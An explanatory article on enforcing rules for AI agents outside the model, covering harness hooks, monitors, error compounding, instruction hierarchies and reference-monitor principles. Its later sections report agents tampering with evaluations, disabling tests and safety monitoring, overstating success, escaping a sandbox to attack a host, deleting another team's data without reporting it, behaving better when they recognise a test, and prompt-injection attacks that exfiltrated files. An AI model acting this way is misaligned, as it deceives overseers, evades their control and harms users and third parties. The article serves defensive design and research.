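# Enforcing AI agent constraints outside the model with monitors and shields

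## How an AI agent acts and where a rule can be placed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. Given a goal, it can search files, send email, edit code or move money on somebody's behalf, choosing each step based on the result of the last. People who deploy agents usually want to forbid some actions. They can give the model a rule, through training or written instructions, and rely on it to comply. They can also put the rule in separate software, outside the model, that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect.

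Computer scientists were writing software to stop actions like this for ordinary programs before language models existed, but its use on agents is recent. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce rules on them, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of work.

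### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Other software has to do the rest, and engineers call that software the harness. In the definition of *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness settles what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its state and when a run may stop. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the company that develops the Claude models, keeps the word for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under.)

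Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice of 180 dollars and to confirm by email. The run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this turn: standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here it names the function `transfer`, with the plumber as recipient and 180 dollars as the amount. No money has moved yet.
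3. The harness takes out the name and the arguments and runs the function, which contacts the bank.
4. The harness adds the bank's reply to the context and the cycle starts again. This time the model proposes `send_email`.

The task ends when the model responds without calling a tool, a convention that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) carries over from coding agents to robots.

Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of the function and whatever result comes back, but not the function's code. After the model has proposed the transfer and before the harness carries it out, the action exists only as a few lines of data. Enforcement outside the model depends on intervals like this, when a program can read those lines, compare them with a rule and discard them.

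A firm can't always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call after it has finished. A check in the firm's own harness can't intercept those calls, but the firm can still decide whether to enable the tool.

### Three rules for one assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant with these same two abilities, sending email and transferring money, under three rules:

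1. No email containing personal data goes to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Transfers to any one recipient stay within a fixed cap each day.
3. Once the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing further.

The two rules look similar when written down, but checking them requires different information. For revocation, a program has to remember one fact. For the cap, it has to keep a running total for each recipient and each day. If the cap is *c*, the total so far today is *s* and the new transfer is *v*, the call may go ahead only when *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. The program can't check the cap by looking at a single transfer. Under a cap of 500 dollars, the ninth transfer of 60 dollars to the same recipient in one day breaks the rule, though it looks the same as the eight before it. The program therefore has to consult the trace, the sequence of actions and observations so far.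 Ray also requires a trusted clock to supply the date, since an assistant that could fill in the date itself could reset the total at any time.

The personal-data rule is harder. Looking up the recipient on a list is trivial, but somebody or something must also decide whether the body of the email contains personal data, and whether a line about a colleague being "out again this week" counts. Ray treats this as a question of meaning that only a fallible judge, typically another model, can answer.

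### Four places to put a rule

Take the cap, at 500 dollars a day, and follow it from the model outwards.

A developer can train the model to respect spending limits. Anthropic, for example, builds training scenarios with ambiguous situations and reinforces Claude for pausing rather than assuming. Training happens before the user sets a cap, so it can teach the model to keep to limits, but the figure of 500 has to come from somewhere else.

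The obvious place to put a rule is the prompt. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds the model's standing instructions out of components, including one for "Behavioral Rules" and others for the agent's persona, memory and tools. If the cap is written there, the model reads it together with the invoices, the emails and everything else in the context. A rule that the user states in conversation is less secure, because many harnesses replace older text with a summary when the context grows too long. Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, Claude Code, warns that this can lose important details.

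The same guide describes a check that runs between proposal and execution. A Claude Code user can register a script, called a hook, that runs before a tool call and receives the tool's name and arguments. If the hook ends with a particular exit code, Claude Code cancels the call and passes the hook's explanation back to the model. The guide's example protects sensitive configuration files from edits. A hook for the cap would add up the day's transfers and block any transfer that would exceed it. *Agentao* (2026) describes a whole harness built on this principle, in which the model may propose an action and the surrounding software determines whether and how to carry it out.

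A person can also do the checking, but their attention may not last. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. The falling attention is more worrying than the approval rate, since most of the requests may well have been fine.

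Finally, the tool or the operating system can enforce the limit. The bank could refuse any transfer above the cap that arrives with the assistant's access key, and the user could revoke access by cancelling the key. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a user can share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but no deleting. The agent can't delete anything there, so no component has to recognise a bad deletion. Similarly, Anthropic points out that an agent can't leak passwords and keys that never enter the closed-off environment where it runs, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a shortcut the model takes.

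An *instructed constraint* is a rule that a developer or user trains or prompts the model to follow, so whether it holds depends on the model. An *enforced constraint* is a rule applied by a check or tool outside the model, which can stop an action whatever the model decides, provided the agent can't bypass or rewrite that check or tool. Anthropic similarly distinguishes training and prompts, which shape what an agent tends to do, from limits on its environment, which bound what it is able to do, though its division is not exactly the same.

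Neither kind of rule is better overall, and most serious deployments will benefit from using both. The bank's limit doesn't take a payment's purpose into account, so it will allow a 180-dollar payment to the wrong plumber. The instruction "pay only invoices for work that was actually done" covers a case that nobody has a program to check, and adding it takes one sentence. An instruction can also keep the model from proposing the forbidden transfer, which leaves less for the check to catch.

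### Misses and false blocks

A monitor here is a component that observes an agent's actions and can block them. A *miss* occurs when it allows a violating action, and a *false block* occurs when it stops a permitted one. Ray defines the miss rate as the share of violating proposed actions that the monitor allows, and the false-block rate as the share of permitted proposed actions that it stops.

A monitor's miss rate is a share of violations, while its false-block rate is a share of harmless actions, so when violations are rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocks are mistaken. If 10 of 1,000 proposed emails break the personal-data rule, a monitor with a 20% miss rate stops 8 of them and lets 2 through. With a 5% false-block rate, it also stops about 50 of the 990 harmless emails. About 50 of the 58 blocked emails are then harmless, and the user will think the monitor is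 nearly always wrong.

A monitor can eliminate misses by blocking every action, or eliminate wrongful blocks by blocking none, but either policy drives the other error rate to 100%. Which error is worse depends on the action. A sent email can't be recalled, whereas wrongly blocking one mostly causes delay, unless the task depended on it. In one Claude Code mode, a model-based check replaces most permission requests. Anthropic reports that this check catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they execute, so it misses about 17%.

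Exact checks can also miss violations. The arithmetic behind the transfer cap is reliable, but if the assistant has a second payment tool that nobody connected to the running total, the total will omit money sent through that tool.

### How small risks add up over a long task

Error rates of one in a hundred sound tolerable for a single action. Agents take many actions, though. Let *p* be the probability of a violation at any one step, and assume that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one has no bearing on the next. The probability that a given step is clean is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *H* steps are clean is (1 − *p*)^*H*. The chance of at least one violation is what remains:

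1 − (1 − *p*)^*H*

With *p* at 1% and 100 steps this comes to about 63%. The chance passes one half at 69 steps.

| Violation probability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real runs fall well inside this range. The agent runs collected for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) averaged 28 steps for software engineering and 33 for computer use, and the longest reached 200. At 1% per step, the formula gives about 25% for 28 steps, 28% for 33 steps and 87% for 200 steps.

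A monitor lowers the risk of a violation, but the risk still grows with the number of steps. If a share *q* of proposals are violations and the monitor misses a share *β* of those, Ray's version of the formula gives the chance that at least one violation gets through in *H* steps as 1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*. With *q* at 1% and, purely as an illustration, the 17% miss rate from Claude Code for *β*, the chance over 100 steps drops from 63% without a monitor to about 16% with one. False blocks accumulate in the same way. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of permitted actions, a run of 100 permitted actions has a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption.

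All of this assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also treats independence as a baseline and notes that dependence between steps can push the result well above or below that baseline.

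Assistants with the same average violation rate per step can have very different chances of a violation over a whole run. Suppose an assistant misreads the cap in one of every 100 runs, breaks it at every step of that run, and never breaks it in the other 99. Its average violation rate per step is 1%, and its chance of a violation over a 100-step run is also 1%. Suppose another assistant breaks the cap exactly once in every 100-step run, at a random step. Its average rate per step is also 1%, but every run contains a violation.

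Measurements suggest that errors cluster. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. These were task mistakes, not rule violations, so they are only indirect evidence here. If violations cluster in the same way, putting the average rate over all steps into the formula will overstate the chance of a first violation, because the average includes violations that followed other violations. The better figure for *p* is the risk of a violation at a step given that none has occurred so far.

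Two results hold even when the risks at different steps are not independent. The first is that the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. Ray uses this to set a target for keeping the total risk of a run of *H* steps below *δ*, which is to hold the risk at each step to *δ*/*H*. For 1% over 100 steps, that means a demanding 0.01% per step. The second is a lower bound. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the risk after every clean history is at least *ε*, the chance of a violation within *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*. This bound doesn't apply to the assistant that misreads the cap in one run out of a hundred, because its remaining risk is zero after one clean step. For an agent whose risk does stay at or above some positive *ε*, the chance of a violation approaches 1 as the number of opportunities grows.

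The *n* in that bound is the number of opportunities to break the rule, which can be smaller than the number of steps. An assistant that reads 90 emails and sends 10 has 10 chances to leak personal data by email. If the risk is 1% each time, the overall risk is 9.6%, whereas counting all 100 steps would give 63%.

A single model's risk per opportunity can also vary. Shen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resume tasks after a long conversation. It completed them unsafely in 1.0% of cases when the user restated the safety rule and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only in the earlier history. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks they could not finish without breaking a documented constraint. Violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% when the models had a stronger tendency to keep working until the job was done.

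## Rules the model is asked to follow

The easiest way to lower the risk at each step is to tell the model the rule. Developers usually write it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places ahead of everything else the model reads. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a system prompt that tells a model to avoid content about real public figures. If a user then asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift, the model should refuse, because the system prompt takes priority over the user's request.

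Nothing in the harness makes the model refuse, though. The model reads its whole context as one long text, with labels showing where each part came from. Only training can teach it how much weight to give each label.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of training in 2024 and called the ranking an instruction hierarchy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, they worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo and used three levels of priority and other language models to grade the results. Willison's blog post from the time, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, highlighted their argument that a model that refuses every instruction in untrusted text will also refuse harmless ones, so it should check whether an instruction fits the goals of the people ranked higher.

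OpenAI now uses four levels, with the system first, then the developer, the user and finally tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. Start with *B*₀, the set of all responses the model could give. Then go down the ranking, and for each role *i* let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy its instructions:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

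Each role narrows the options left by the roles above it, and the model ignores any role whose instructions would leave it with no options. For example, if the developer caps the assistant's transfers at 500 dollars a day for each recipient and the user asks for a 600-dollar transfer to the plumber, no response satisfies both, so the model follows the developer's cap.

The formula works less well on a different case. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a 180-dollar invoice, and the invoice contains a line asking for another 300 dollars to a second account. Neither payment breaks the cap, and the user never ruled out a second one, so the formula, read literally, has the assistant make both. OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, since under the policy in its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. But to do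 that, the model has to work out that the user wanted only the first payment, which it can't learn from a ranking.

Guo and colleagues trained the ranking with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training strengthens the tendencies behind the ones that score well. Each task pairs a simple rule from a trusted role, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", with a message from a less trusted role designed to make the model break it. A second model, with no safety guardrails, writes this message by testing a draft on the model in training and revising it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. A short Python program then grades the final response.

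The rules are deliberately easy enough for the model to follow, so if it fails to answer "Yes" or "No", it has followed the wrong instruction. Grading by program also removes a weakness of the 2024 work, because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a model that grades it. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure, so a model can't do well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

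Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, in this way, with the following results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Correct when developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
| Correct when system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
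| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

This is a large improvement with a modest loss in chat quality, but people who adapted their attacks still got past the trained model about 12% of the time. The training also didn't help when system and developer instructions conflicted, which is the conflict that matters to a platform whose business customers write their own instructions.

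Smaller models can do far worse. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on tool-use tasks with conflicting instructions. The model got 4.39% right when it answered directly and 26.60% when it reasoned first. A prompt that explained the ranking of instructions raised this to 33.25%, and training on the ranking raised it to 38.66%. When the instructions agreed, the same model got between 72% and 84% right, so it could mostly do the tasks but had trouble choosing between conflicting instructions.

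Real organisations may need more levels of instruction priority than current models have learned. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training for five levels, including one for each user's own configuration. Any two of these levels can conflict, which gives ten possible pairs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five levels, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more.

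Developers also train models on written principles, which are broader than individual rules. Typically, a grading model compares candidate responses with the principles, and training reinforces the responses that fit best. OpenAI publishes its principles and their ranking in a document called the Model Spec. A company deploying a model can add its own principles in the system prompt, but how well they work depends on the model's training. The fall in unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% was measured between two models that had both received a written safety policy.

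### What plain language can cover

One of OpenAI's examples is a maths tutor whose developer has written "Help the User without giving away the answer." To comply, a model has to tell a hint from an answer, for any problem and however the student phrases the plea. It's hard to imagine the program that would check this. Guo and colleagues' own tests of such rules often used a language model as the grader, because a Python script couldn't do the job. Yet training on rules that Python can check seems to have carried over, with the trained model withholding the answer 99% of the time. (It had scored 96 to 97% before, so there wasn't much room to improve.)

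Whether a message conflicts with a rule can depend on its context as well as its wording. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system prompt prohibits sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent then reads an email. Depending on the rest of the conversation, the same email can be plain information or an implied request to send the details out. A filter that checked only the email would have to treat both cases the same way.

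An instruction can also apply to situations its author never thought of. For example, "Don't share project details outside the organisation" applies to sharing through file links, calendar invitations and any tools the developer adds later.

People can write these rules without a formal language. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a retail policy that uses one English sentence to require an agent to confirm the customer's identity before proceeding with any task. The paper's formal version has three conditions and covers only one tool, which retrieves order details.

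### How often models comply

Kamath and colleagues measured compliance on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent receives a written policy of ordinary shop or airline rules, along with tools for changing orders or flight bookings. As a baseline for their rule checker, Agent-C, they ran models with nothing to stop a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy on tool use in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 37.79%.

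The airline tasks make such failures hard to notice because some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that with gpt-4o-mini, a cheap older model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The stronger GPT-5.2 still proposed changes that the paper's code checks rejected in 43 of 250 runs, though some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

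All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The security company Gray Swan covers current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

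The 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is a cheating rate, which isn't the same as the rate at which it disobeys instructions. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. Some of these acts could break a written rule, and others only an unwritten expectation. Gray Swan doesn't say in its overview how many scenarios state the rule to the model, and it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The confidence intervals are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

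### Rules in the text that don't get applied

Models sometimes break rules stated in their prompts. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, the system prompt said that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund on PayPal and threatened to complain if refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund. The customer's pressure may explain the attempt, but the policy clearly ruled it out.

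The gap between the open-weight models and GPT-5 suggests that stronger models do this less, but the rejected bookings from GPT-5.2 suggest that they still do it.

Models are more likely to lose track of a rule in a long conversation. The clearest case is Shen and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5.5 completed tasks unsafely far more often when the user didn't restate the safety rule. A harness can easily repeat the rule at every turn, but someone has to know in advance which sentences in a long conversation are rules. Results for one model don't show whether stronger models lose track of rules less often.

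### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attempt to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker puts them in content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket, a web page, or an email, which anyone who knows the address can send.

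EchoLeak is a well-known vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes it as a way to extract data through an indirect injection without the user doing anything.

Cross also gives OpenAI's figures from October 7, 2026 for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure matters more for agents. If each planted instruction had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an agent that encountered 24 of them would be slightly more likely than not to follow at least one. Most agents won't encounter nearly that many in a day, but an attacker can keep emailing the same agent until an injection succeeds.

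Gray Swan measures the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The last two are open-weight models. Google's newest models did better than OpenAI's on this measure but worse on cheating, so a model that resists one kind of failure won't necessarily resist another.

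Newer models are clearly better at resisting the attacks that testers use. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter recalls that "ignore previous instructions" used to work, and says attackers now write long passages that gradually shift from looking like instructions to looking like context.

An attacker may be able to make an agent do something harmful without instructing it to. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares two tests of Claude Code in the mode that replaces permission requests with an automatic check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. His website never told the agent to do anything harmful, but it was built so that an agent given a harmless request to summarise a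 page would run the attacker's file while troubleshooting.

If the firm's 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would put the true success rate for attacks of that kind below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The runs don't measure the rate for other kinds of attack. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help much against Rehberger's method either, since there was no low-ranked instruction for the model to reject.

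### Goals that outweigh the rule

A model may also understand a rule, say so, and break it to finish the task. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports an experiment in which four leading models received 24 variations of a sorting task, some of them impossible to complete honestly. On the impossible ones, the models often tampered with the evaluation to pass, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it, and they often acknowledged that this was dishonest. Clearer wording wouldn't have prevented this. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that violations doubled when models had a stronger tendency to keep working.

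The same pattern appears in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% and severe overstatement of success in around 2%, though these sessions may overlap. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

The largest incident so far took place at OpenAI in July 2026, during a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents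 wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they researched how to alter their own transcripts, so they had a fair idea of what the intended way was.

The case is mixed evidence about instructions. The agents were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no internet access, but they got out. So an enforced constraint failed, as did whatever the agents had learned about acceptable behaviour.

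The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models are less likely to put their goal ahead of the rules. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that in one study of impossible tasks the more capable models generally cheated more. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. But Gray Swan's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Probably ability gives a model more ways to cheat and training determines how often it uses them, which would explain how a capable model can end up at either end of the table.

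Some of the improvement may also be specific to tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, benchmarks will overstate how well they follow rules in real work.

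### Permission read too broadly

An agent can also do damage by interpreting a permission too broadly. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which someone asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The task involved deleting files, but the instruction didn't say whose, and the agent chose the interpretation that let it complete the task.

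Zhang found the same fault in real sessions, where agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation in August 2026.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness is the most common complaint, appearing in 43.4% of the reports. Destructive actions, such as deleting data, appear in 17.2%. About 3% describe severe harm, meaning harm that was critical or couldn't be undone. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a routine success.

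It is hard to say whether stronger models overreach less. Gray Swan's headline rate dropped from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which is encouraging, but that rate combines overreach with other kinds of cheating. We can't tell from the public reports either, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are also giving stronger models broader permissions, so a model that overreaches less often could still do more damage when it does.

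## What makes a constraint external to the model

An enforced constraint holds only if the agent can't bypass or rewrite the check. Computer security engineers worked out what this requires in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user who already had an account and could run any program, so keeping outsiders away wasn't enough. An agent is in a similar position to that user. Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent running on a laptop can typically access whatever its user can, often including the files, the network and the credentials in memory.

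### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed sending every access through one checkpoint, the reference monitor. When a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether that program's user has permission. Anderson pictured the permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". The checkpoint has to meet three conditions:

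1. The system consults it on every access.
2. The programs it supervises can't tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The size condition is the least obvious. Anderson's reasoning was that people need to know the monitor works in all cases, and they can't learn this by hiring a team to break in. If the team fails, the system may be secure, or the team may have missed something. (In 1972 the question hadn't come up, since no such team was known to have failed.)

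Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial computer, the HIS 635. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the memory check while most of the operating system ran, so the check didn't cover every access. The operating system didn't qualify as the monitor either, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

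In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for secure systems, including simplicity and "complete mediation", which means checking every access. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that some of the principles had become standard practice but that these two "have failed to thrive". A monitor for an agent will probably fall short of them somewhere too, and it helps its builders to know where.

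### Applying the conditions to the assistant

The check for the transfer cap has to cover every way of moving money, not just the `transfer` tool. If the assistant also has a browser logged in to the bank, or can run commands that contact the bank directly, the developer has to cover those routes or remove them. Standing orders complicate the check because one permitted call can move money every month without another tool call.

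Coverage can also fail over time. A program may look up a permission once and store the answer, because that is faster than looking it up on every call. If it stores the answer at ten o'clock that the user has granted access, and the user revokes access at eleven, the assistant can go on sending email.

The check must also examine the same thing the tool will act on. Anthropic gives the example of symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If a program approves the link's own location and then follows it, a link inside a shared folder can take the agent to a file outside it.

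To prevent tampering, the developer has to protect the check's code and everything the check relies on, including the 500-dollar figure, the list of approved recipients, the running total and the clock. If the harness keeps the running total in an ordinary file and the assistant has a file-editing tool, the assistant could reset the total without touching the check, perhaps while innocently tidying up. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from writing to its settings files because, as Anthropic explains, a command that edited them could grant itself permissions. In a real case of tampering, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

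Outsiders can also tamper with the settings that define checks. Claude Code lets users add checks through hooks in a project's settings, but it used to read those settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. An attacker could add a hook that ran code when a developer opened the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

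The program that enforces the cap is short enough for a person to test thoroughly. The personal-data rule relies on a language model to judge each email, and nobody can test that model on every possible email. The developer can still build a check that the assistant can't avoid or change, but can't verify that the model's judgements are right. The developer can, however, verify the small program around the model, which has to call it for every email and apply its decision.

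Several small checks can also interfere with each other. In *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017) analysed 25 components that correct how Android apps use the phone's resources. One made an app release the media player when the user left the app, and another made the app stop playback. Each worked alone, but with both active, the app could release the player before trying to stop it, which caused an error because the app no longer held the player. The analysis found this problem before anyone ran the components. It combined models of the components, the app and the player, then searched the result for broken rules and dead ends.

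The assistant could have the same problem. If a privacy check masks account numbers in transfer requests, a cap check that runs afterwards can't total the transfers to each recipient.

### Logs, filters, sandboxes and permissions

Developers use many other safeguards besides enforcing monitors. Suppose the assistant has already sent the plumber 400 dollars today and now proposes sending another 180, which would exceed the 500-dollar cap.

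| Safeguard | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Log | Goes through, and the log records it |
| After-the-fact alert | Goes through, and the user gets a message |
| Output filter on the assistant's replies | Goes through, because the filter examines only replies |
| Sandbox | Goes through if the assistant can reach the bank |
| Access permission | Goes through if the assistant may make transfers |
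| Tool that refuses invalid requests | Stops, if the tool applies the cap |
| Enforcing monitor that applies the cap | Stops before the tool runs |

A log helps people investigate afterwards, but it may show little. Anthropic points out that when a malicious web page or file has steered an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers its software for controlling agents, also warns that the software's logs record what an agent attempted and whether it was allowed, but not whether the action worked.

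Whether an output filter enforces anything depends on where it runs. A filter that checks an email before the harness sends it is an enforcing monitor for email, but one that checks only the closing summary can't stop actions the assistant has already taken.

Sandboxes and access permissions are also enforced constraints, but they usually apply much coarser rules than a cap. According to Red Hat's *Why prompt-level guardrails aren't enough*, permissions determine what an agent is allowed to do, while a sandbox limits what it can reach even when it does something unexpected. An ordinary permission doesn't depend on what has happened earlier in the run. In an example from Microsoft, an agent can safely use a credential to post a meeting summary to Slack, but the same credential becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

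A sandbox can work as its makers intended and still let data out. Claude Cowork's sandbox permitted connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to run. Anthropic describes an attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox let the files through because their destination was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a check that rejects any request without the session's own key.

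A tool can also apply the rule itself. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement a "protected subsystem", whose data other programs can reach only through set entry points. A payment tool fits this description if it alone holds the bank key and the running total, and it refuses any transfer that would exceed the cap. But many tools refuse only malformed requests, including the airline tools that carried out bookings the policy forbade.

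### Borderline cases

Developers sometimes use the same model as both agent and checker, with a different prompt for each job. If the prompt tells the assistant to review each transfer before proposing it, the rule is still an instructed constraint, because the assistant may skip the review or ignore its result. If the harness makes a separate call to the model for every transfer and blocks any transfer the model rejects, the constraint is enforced. It may still not be a good constraint, because text that misleads the model as an agent may also mislead it as a checker, and the agent writes some of the text that the checker reads.

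A developer might give an assistant a tool called `check_cap` and tell it to use the tool before paying anyone. Even if the program behind the tool works perfectly, the assistant can pay without calling it. The developer can enforce the check by making it issue a one-time code for a particular recipient and amount, and making the payment tool refuse any transfer without a matching code.

Software can also restrict the text while the model generates it. A model produces text in small pieces and scores every possible next piece, and the software that picks among them can exclude any that would lead to a forbidden tool call. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C uses this technique. The restriction is still external, because the software applies it and the model can't override it. But it doesn't cover every route to the same action. Software that blocks large amounts in calls to the `transfer` tool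 doesn't stop the model from writing a shell script that contacts the bank.

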